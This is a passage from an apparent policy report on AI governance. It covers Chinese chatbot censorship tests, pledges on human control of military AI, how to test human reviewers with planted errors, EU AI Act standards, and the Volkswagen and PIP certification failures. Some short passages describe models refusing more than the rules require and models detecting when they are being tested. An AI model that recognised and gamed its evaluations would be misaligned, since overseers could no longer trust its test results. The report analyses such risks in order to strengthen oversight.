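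The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove regulation caused the difference. But ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect.

Refusal rates this high don't necessarily breach the 5% limit on refusing questions about China's politics and history. The limit applies only to questions that a company has chosen for its must-answer bank, and Pan and Xu drew most of their questions from topics that the government is known to censor. The answer about Liu isn't a refusal and contains nothing subversive, so whether it passes depends on whether the marker considers it "false and harmful information".

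Newer models behave similarly. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often models complied with requests involving harmless claims and requests involving criticisms of China like those in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the China-critical ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a compliance rate 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of those 200 prompts. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the harmless ones.

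Results can also depend on who runs the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on sensitive Chinese topics differed markedly from those of a mostly Western comparison group, but answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. An assessor therefore has to test the service people will use, including any filters around the model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. The pattern fits Article 17, which singles out services with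 a "capacity for social mobilization".

Companies may make their chatbots refuse more questions than the rules require because a banned answer can bring a penalty, while an unnecessary refusal carries little risk. Liu and colleagues also found that models prompted in Chinese tended to deflect questions instead of refusing them, so a test that counts only refusals would miss some of the censorship. This is a problem for any government that tests models in several languages.

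### An exact test of a disputed value

China's standard is good evidence that even abstract values can be tested. With a list of risks, a bank of questions and a pass mark, two trained markers could probably agree on most answers without agreeing on what socialism is. But the test covers only part of what "core socialist values" means. Democracy and freedom are among the twelve values, yet an answer can pass without promoting either, because the markers look only for banned content. This is a problem of construct validity, and more questions of the same kind would not fix it.

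An exact test does not make the underlying value right, or acceptable abroad. If Thailand put insults to the monarchy in the first group of risks, or Germany put Holocaust denial there, the margin of error on 1,000 questions would still be about two points. A regulator in Brazil would have good reason to test for gender discrimination but none to test for harm to China's national image, even though the calculation is the same for both.

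An overall score of 94% would be of very little use to that regulator, since it combines both. Separate results for the sixteen risks on discrimination and personal rights would be more useful if they came with the questions, the answers and the marking rules. Companies already give the CAC their test questions, but its public notices contain no scores.

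## Pledges to keep humans in control of AI

In November 2026, the American, Chinese and British governments all endorsed the principle of human control of AI within two weeks, but none of them defined it. China tests chatbots by reading their answers, but that method can't test human control, which depends on what the people around a system know, have time for and are allowed to do.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

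Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also gave a narrower version in the same interview, saying no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The narrower version would let a person launch a bombing campaign and leave software to pick every target, whereas the broader one would require a person to take part in each choice.

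The Chinese account differs again. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention weapons. The two governments were clearer in November 2024, when both reported that Xi and President Joe Biden had met and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

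Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. The White House said the presidents had agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They discussed it again in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

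### The Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and "step in". Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

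So far only Britain has made any promises, and they concern the process. It will put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and its AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the Miami summit and help evaluate companies' models. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent but has not required it. He is putting an international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report from 4 December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

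Developers may be unable to meet the first guardrail. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, the day before the announcement, two directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Noticing a fault and stepping in is a more modest goal, and an outsider could test it.

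### Four kinds of control

People who promise "control" may mean that a person approves each decision, can stop the system, sets its goals, or answers for the results. A system can have some of these kinds of control without the others. Many warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The crew decide when to switch the gun on or off and what it may fire at, and the captain answers for what it hits. But nobody approves each shot, because the missile may be seconds away. By contrast, a clerk who approves every decision of a benefits system did not choose its goals and probably can't shut it down.

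Bessent described a form of approval. Burnham's first guardrail covers goals and stopping, and the Dumfries House Principles call for accountability. Xi's phrase could mean any of these four kinds of control.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats have debated human control of AI longest in the case of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over each attack. The group included the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where a soldier just presses a button whenever a light comes on.

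The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A system has to meet two conditions:

1. Tracking. The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a school bus stops beside a tank, the commander has a reason to call off the attack. A weapon that would fire anyway fails this condition, even if the commander approved the attack a minute earlier.
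2. Tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and also understands their own moral responsibility for its effects. Suppose an engineer knows that the sensor confuses buses with tanks but assumes that its use is the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but has never heard of the fault. Neither of them meets the condition.

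On this account, a ship's gun firing at missiles over an empty sea can be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves the shots, while a drone can lack such control even if somebody approves every shot. That seems right, but it makes compliance harder to inspect. An inspector can see whether a weapon has an "approve" button, but needs many trials to find out what the weapon would do if a bus appeared. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count if the designer, the commander and the government disagree.

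### Where the weapons talks stand

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and restricts weapons through separate protocols, such as a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible set of rules. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, summarises them. States should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. They should also limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible.

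These are nearly criteria, but they lack thresholds. An inspector could check whether a commander had set a limit on the area, but not whether 5,000 square kilometres was too much. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, but is not in the final text. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in major changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were deleted. Russia's position would let each state choose a test it could hardly fail. It called human control important for complying with the laws of war, but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods", according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

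The definition leaves another gap because it excludes weapons if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. An army whose soldiers click "approve" on a list of targets drawn up by software could argue that its system isn't an autonomous weapon, though the ordinary laws of war would still apply to it.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Decisions need consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. The expert group will instead spend ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 writing an "instrument", and will then recommend whether it should be binding. The United States had proposed a non-binding text with a first version by the end of 2029, while Austria, Brazil, Mexico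 and four other states had wanted a draft protocol within a year. In October, a UN General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, had voted 163 to 5 to move to negotiations, with the United States and Russia against and China abstaining. The conference also failed to agree on its own agenda. The US government helped to prevent talks on a binding agreement similar to the Shenzhen one in the same week that Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement.

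### From the principle to criteria

Approval is the easiest kind of control to turn into a test. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that effective oversight requires a person to have the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. An auditor could look for evidence of most of these conditions.

| Criterion | Indicator | Warning sign |
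|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has time to decide | Seconds spent on a request, compared with its length | A 600-word request approved in four seconds |
| The reviewer has the information | Share of cases in which the reviewer opens the underlying evidence | The screen shows only the AI's own summary |
| The reviewer can refuse | Share of refusals that stand | Managers reverse most refusals or mark staff down for them |
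| The reviewer notices mistakes | Share of planted errors caught | Nobody has ever planted any |

The first warning sign has precedents. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each bombing target that an AI system suggested. The army replied that its analysts must examine every target independently.

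### A planted-error test

Airports already test their baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a hospital's computer systems, under a rule that a trained employee with the power to refuse must approve every change. Each reviewer gets 400 requests in a seven-hour shift, which leaves 63 seconds for each. Over five days, testers slip 50 harmful requests in among 1,950 real ones. One would delete the backups, and another would switch off a warning about allergies. A safeguard stops these from running if the reviewer approves them. Here is how four imaginary reviewers might do:

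| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Real requests refused | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 1,950 (0%) | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 50 of 50 (100%) | 1,950 of 1,950 (100%) | 0 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 5 of 50 (10%) | 195 of 1,950 (10%) | 0 |
| Reads the requests | 40 of 50 (80%) | 39 of 1,950 (2%) | 78 points |

All four reviewers satisfy the rule, so on paper the hospital's compliance is 100% whichever of them is on duty. The catch rate is low for the first reviewer but misleadingly high for the second, so the tester also needs the rate at which each reviewer refuses good requests. The difference between the two rates will be about zero for a reviewer who can't tell good requests from bad ones, however many they refuse.

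The fourth reviewer's 80% is also imprecise. It is based on only 50 planted errors, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, this reviewer sees about two harmful requests a week and, at 80%, misses roughly 20 a year.

In ordinary work the reviewer would probably miss more. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools, in a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. The hospital's testers have raised the share of harmful requests from 0.1% to more than 2%, which may keep the reviewer unusually alert. If they planted only two harmful requests a week to limit this effect, they would need 25 weeks to reach 50. The planted errors also have to be as subtle as real ones, so the hospital should not write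 them itself, for the same reason that Chinese companies should not write their own exam questions.

### Automation bias

A reviewer who reads every request may still rely too much on the machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

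Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

The bias isn't universal. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people in the Netherlands, including civil servants, were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, since people can defer too much to both. But it suggests that the results depend on the task, so a hospital or an army would have to test its own reviewers.

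### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that requiring human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever approved the decision. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. A democratic body would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

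Some evidence that people can resist an automated system's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. But the staff also had information from the calls and the county's records, while a reviewer who sees only an AI's summary has no such independent information.

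Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) reply that a person in the loop can do other useful jobs, such as treating an applicant with respect or slowing down a hasty process. They want lawmakers to specify which job the person is there to do. This is a good reason to have people in the loop, but not to call the result control. A sympathetic official who never changes a decision may be worth employing, but doesn't keep the AI in check. Neither reply removes the need for the evidence Green demands, some of which the planted-error test would supply.

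### The same drone with the switch flipped

A regulator can order a hospital in its own country to run the test. A rival army is much harder to check, because the same drone can fly with or without human approval. The difference may be one setting, which a technician can change after the inspectors leave. An army also has a strong reason to keep an automatic mode in case the enemy jams the radio link. Many AI agents can likewise run with or without human approval of each command. Monitoring computing power would not reveal a switch from one mode to the other either.

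Shortly before the September agreement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep a provision under which only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission. The criterion is clear, but foreign inspectors could not confirm compliance by looking at the weapon.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. States would record every attack, including the operator's order, and keep the records secret. They would hand over only a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If an attack later came under suspicion, the state would release that record and inspectors would check it against the hash. A match would prove that nobody had edited the record since the state handed over the hash, but not that the operator was a person or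 was paying attention.

| Remedy | What it could show | How a state could cheat | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed logs | Who approved an attack, and how quickly | Have a script press "approve" | Little from the hashes; sensor quality and tactics from any log released |
| Exercises with observers | Whether operators catch planted false targets and can stop the weapon | Use a mode for the exercise that it would not use in war | Reaction times, and how the weapon behaves when jammed |
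| Inspection after an incident | What happened in one attack | Delay access or destroy records | How the weapon performs and fails in combat |
| Reading the software | Whether a mode without approval exists | Install another version afterwards | Nearly everything, including how to defeat the weapon |

States are least likely to accept the most revealing check, because it is also the one a rival would most like to have. Exercises look like the most realistic start for the United States and China, because each could use an older weapon whose abilities the other already knows. Observers could place a bus among the tanks and count how often the operator calls off the attack. A good result would show that the operators can exercise control, but not that their commanders would let them do so in a war.

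## European standards and product certification under the AI Act

The 27 countries of the European Union have accepted one another's checks on toys, lifts and medical devices for decades. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the same method to AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### How the method works

Until the 1980s, European governments tried to agree on the technical details of each product in legislation, which could take many years. Under the New Approach, which they adopted in 1985, the law sets only "essential requirements" and private bodies write the details. For example, EU law requires toys for children under three to be too big to swallow or inhale. Under the European standard, a toy fails if any loose part fits entirely inside a small cylinder 31.7 millimetres across.

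For AI, the steps are:

1. The European Parliament and the member states' governments pass a law with essential requirements.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for those requirements.
3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard. National standards bodies invite public comments and normally vote on the result.
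4. The Commission compares the standard with the law. If it is satisfied, it lists the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. The maker of an AI system carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements, or has an outside body do it. The maker then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.
6. The maker can sell the system in every member state. National authorities check systems already on the market and can order a maker to fix or withdraw one.

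A system that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then bear the burden of disproving that assumption. The maker holds most of the evidence, whereas in the prison cases the burden fell on the side with the records. However, authorities can demand documents and, in some cases, source code.

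Standards are voluntary, but a maker that doesn't follow them must work out for itself how to comply with the law and then convince the authorities that it has. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

A single assessment gives access to the whole EU market because governments give up the right to add their own tests for the same risks. Germany could ban a British laser game because no EU law covered such games, but it can't normally block hiring software that complies with the AI Act. If one country's authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can restrict the system and notify the others. Unless another authority or the Commission objects within three months, the other countries must restrict it too.

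### Who assesses which systems

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Most makers of such systems can assess their own compliance.

| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including employment, education, credit and public benefits | Software that ranks job applicants | The maker |
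| Biometric systems | Face recognition in a crowd | The maker, if it fully applies listed standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already need an outside check | A surgical robot | Normally the outside body that checks the product |

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are mostly private companies that a national authority has approved, often on the basis of accreditation. The maker chooses and pays them. If a biometric system is intended for police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

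Unlike New York, the EU sets requirements that hiring software can fail, but it lets the maker judge whether its software meets them. If a violation is discovered, the maker can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A maker can also decide that its system is exempt, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task such as removing duplicate applications. The maker must write down its reasons and show them to an authority on request, which New York doesn't require. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

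Whether makers of biometric systems can assess their own products depends on which standards are ready. Too few are ready for a maker of face-recognition software to choose self-assessment yet. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, says the same thing happened with cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until the standards arrived in 2025. Completing the AI standards may therefore reduce the number of systems that outsiders check.

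### From "sufficiently representative" to a test

Article 10 of the Act requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". It also requires makers to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn these requirements into specifications for collecting and preparing data, finding bias and measuring the quality of datasets. The two bodies are writing one standard on data quality and another on bias.

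An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 5259-2, illustrates what such a document can contain. It offers ways to measure how complete, balanced and representative a dataset is, but organisations choose their own target values.

Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants. Its test data include 1,080 people known to be qualified, of whom 80 are over 55. The software wrongly rejects 16 of those 80 (20%), compared with 120 of the 1,000 younger people (12%). With only 80 older people, the 95% margin of error on the 20% figure is about nine points, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. To reduce that margin to three points, the company would need about 680 qualified applicants over 55.

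A technical committee could reasonably require makers of an AI system to describe the people it is for, compare them with the people in the data, include enough of each group to measure errors reliably, and record what is missing. An auditor could check each step.

None of this settles whether a gap of eight points is acceptable. Article 9 requires the maker to test its system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no level, whereas toymakers must all use a cylinder of the same size. The software would pass if the company had set a limit of ten points in its plan, but a more cautious company with a limit of five would fail the same software on the same data.

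Some of this flexibility is justified, because the Act covers uses ranging from exam marking to border control and one limit would hardly suit them all. But the committee could write separate limits for separate uses. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it would check that standards leave no room for arbitrary choices and that others can reproduce their tests. A standard that let each maker pick its own limit would arguably fail the first check.

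### One standard so far

The only standard on the list is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Quality management here means a company's procedures for tasks such as design, testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents. An auditor can use the standard to check whether the company has a procedure for setting limits on errors, but not whether those limits are right.

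Under the Commission's checklist, standards should set requirements for products, not for a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has to be an exception because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, but rejected it because its concept of "risk" differs from the Act's.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Smith blames the complexity of the work, the short timetable and the need for a large, diverse committee to reach consensus on subjects with no established practice. He adds that Europe's cement standard has been under revision for more than a decade,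 and suggests that AI may be harder to standardise.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that an AI standard could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, still went to a vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The Official Journal listed it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

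In July, the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were open for public comment. Those on bias and data quality were with the Commission, and Danish Standards expected a public consultation in September. In October, the Parliament's timeline still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for most listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems.

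The Commission had wanted the start date for the duties to depend on when the standards were ready, with a final date by which they would apply regardless. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That seems wise, because companies with experts on the committee could otherwise have delayed their own duties by working slowly. But the duties will now apply in December 2027 even if the standard on bias is not finished.

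### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

Engineers have long written standards for cement and toys, and the public has shown little interest in who those engineers were. AI standards are more controversial because they concern discrimination, privacy and access to public services. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, although they had little experience of fundamental rights.

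In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of the process. The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) held that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the commercial interest in keeping harmonised standards for toys behind a paywall. The group argued that if standards are law, the public should know who writes them and be able to read the minutes of their meetings.

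The Commission replied that a draft is not law until the Official Journal lists it, so the rulings do not cover drafts, minutes or lists of experts. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's reading of the rulings is reasonable, but it gives the public full access only after the committee has made its choices. Anyone can comment during the public consultation, but most of the text is settled by then.

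The two sides also disagree about who is on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right if some of the independents are consultants. Outsiders can't easily check, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under the code of conduct, participants are not supposed to reveal one another's affiliations. The Commission said it had no official statistics either.

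Some groups outside industry have influence. An association of small businesses chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, and a consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not only AI. The European Trade Union Confederation receives about €366,000 and leads a group on making the committee more inclusive. The Commission argues that industry should also have a central role, because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards.

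The Commission also has a veto. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems such as the level of detail in the requirements. After a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. But the Commission says it cannot interfere in the technical content of a standard that fits the law. If the law requires only that a risk be acceptable, a wide range of standards would fit.

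The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and that the Commission's review of standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her office publicised the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

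A committee of engineers is well placed to decide how many older applicants a test needs, but it has no special claim to decide how much more often software may wrongly reject them than younger ones. If the standard leaves out that limit, the decision passes to the software's maker rather than to elected politicians, and the maker's deliberations are even less public than the committee's. Under the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

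### COMPL-AI's attempt to supply the numbers

In October 2024, without waiting for the committee, Philipp Guldimann and colleagues from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which they called the first technical interpretation of the Act. They translated six of the Act's principles, such as transparency and fairness, into 18 technical requirements. These principles go back to the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group. One requirement is that a model should resist attempts to hijack it with malicious instructions. The researchers chose 27 benchmarks to measure the requirements, with scores from 0 to 1.

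The researchers tested 12 language models. Reuters reported that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus highest at 0.89. Despite these averages, some models scored poorly in individual categories such as discriminatory output, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat scored 0.37. The researchers also found that the available benchmarks were too limited for some requirements, including privacy and copyright.

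COMPL-AI showed that the Act's requirements can be turned into numerical scores in a few months. But the researchers chose the benchmarks, and no law establishes whether a score of 0.37 is a fail. The Act's high-risk duties apply to systems with a particular purpose, while COMPL-AI tests models without reference to a specific use. A model might write unbiased stories and still rank older applicants too low.

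A Commission spokesperson welcomed the project as a first step, but a good score gives a company no presumption of conformity. In 2025, LatticeFlow tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported weak cybersecurity. The same year, Matteo Prandi and colleagues compared nearly 195,000 benchmark questions with the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which fall under separate rules. Most of the questions were about reliability or bias, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight.

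### PIP, a fraud with a certified quality system

The European method has failed badly at least twice, and both failures are relevant to AI. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women around the world. From about 2001 it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its documents. The implants carried the CE mark throughout, because TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and design file.

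TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't inspect the company's business records or test the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide everything to do with the unapproved gel before the inspectors came. The invoices would have revealed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

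Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and the French medicines regulator received reports of this and a tip-off. In March 2010 its inspectors visited the factory and saw discarded containers of industrial silicone outside. The regulator took the implants off the market within weeks, and a French court later sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. By then the EU had changed its rules, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples.

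The AI Act requires notified bodies to audit a maker's quality system periodically and lets them run extra tests. It does not require surprise visits, though national authorities can make them. An AI company could change its product more easily than PIP did, by replacing the certified model with a cheaper one over a weekend. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but that depends on the company admitting it made one. An auditor could check for undisclosed changes by sending the same test cases to the live system every month and comparing the answers with those from the original assessment.

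### Volkswagen, a car that recognised the test

PIP hid the evidence from its inspectors. Volkswagen let regulators measure its cars, but programmed its diesels to fully control emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, only during laboratory tests. The engine software detected a test from signs such as speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running.

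The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europe that diesels sold in America were clean. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drive them around California and beyond. In the results, published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit was achievable.

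California's regulator questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American officials had refused to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat emissions tests.

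Most of the diesel cars with the cheating software were in Europe, where approval in one member state is valid in all, so when one authority missed the cheating, the cars could be sold across the EU. EU law already banned such software, and in 2011 the Commission's scientists had reported that diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but no European authority checked whether software was the cause. The EU introduced road tests for new models in 2017, and since 2020 the Commission has been able to check cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

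An AI model may detect that it is being tested without being programmed to do so. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people could. A company that publishes its test questions makes its tests easier to detect.

An authority could test a high-risk system by examining what it does in ordinary use. The Act makes this easier by requiring these systems to keep logs and their makers to monitor them after sale. For a hiring tool, the authority could take 500 real applications from the logs, have people assess them without seeing the tool's ranking, and compare the tool's error rates with those in the maker's file. It would need assessors and access to sensitive personal data.

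### Beyond the EU's borders

The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including the United States, Japan, Australia and Switzerland. Under most of them, each side accepts the work of the other's approved testers, but products must still meet the rules of the place where they are sold. An approved American laboratory, for example, can test a radio for sale in Europe but must use European requirements. The agreements cover only certain products, such as telecoms equipment, machinery or medicines, and the list varies from country to country.

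Switzerland's agreement goes further, because the country has aligned many of its product rules with the EU's. But when new EU medical device rules took effect in May 2021, the EU refused to update that part of the agreement after wider talks with Switzerland had collapsed. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, which were no less safe than before. Britain's notified bodies had lost their power to certify products for the EU market that January, when the post-Brexit transition period ended.

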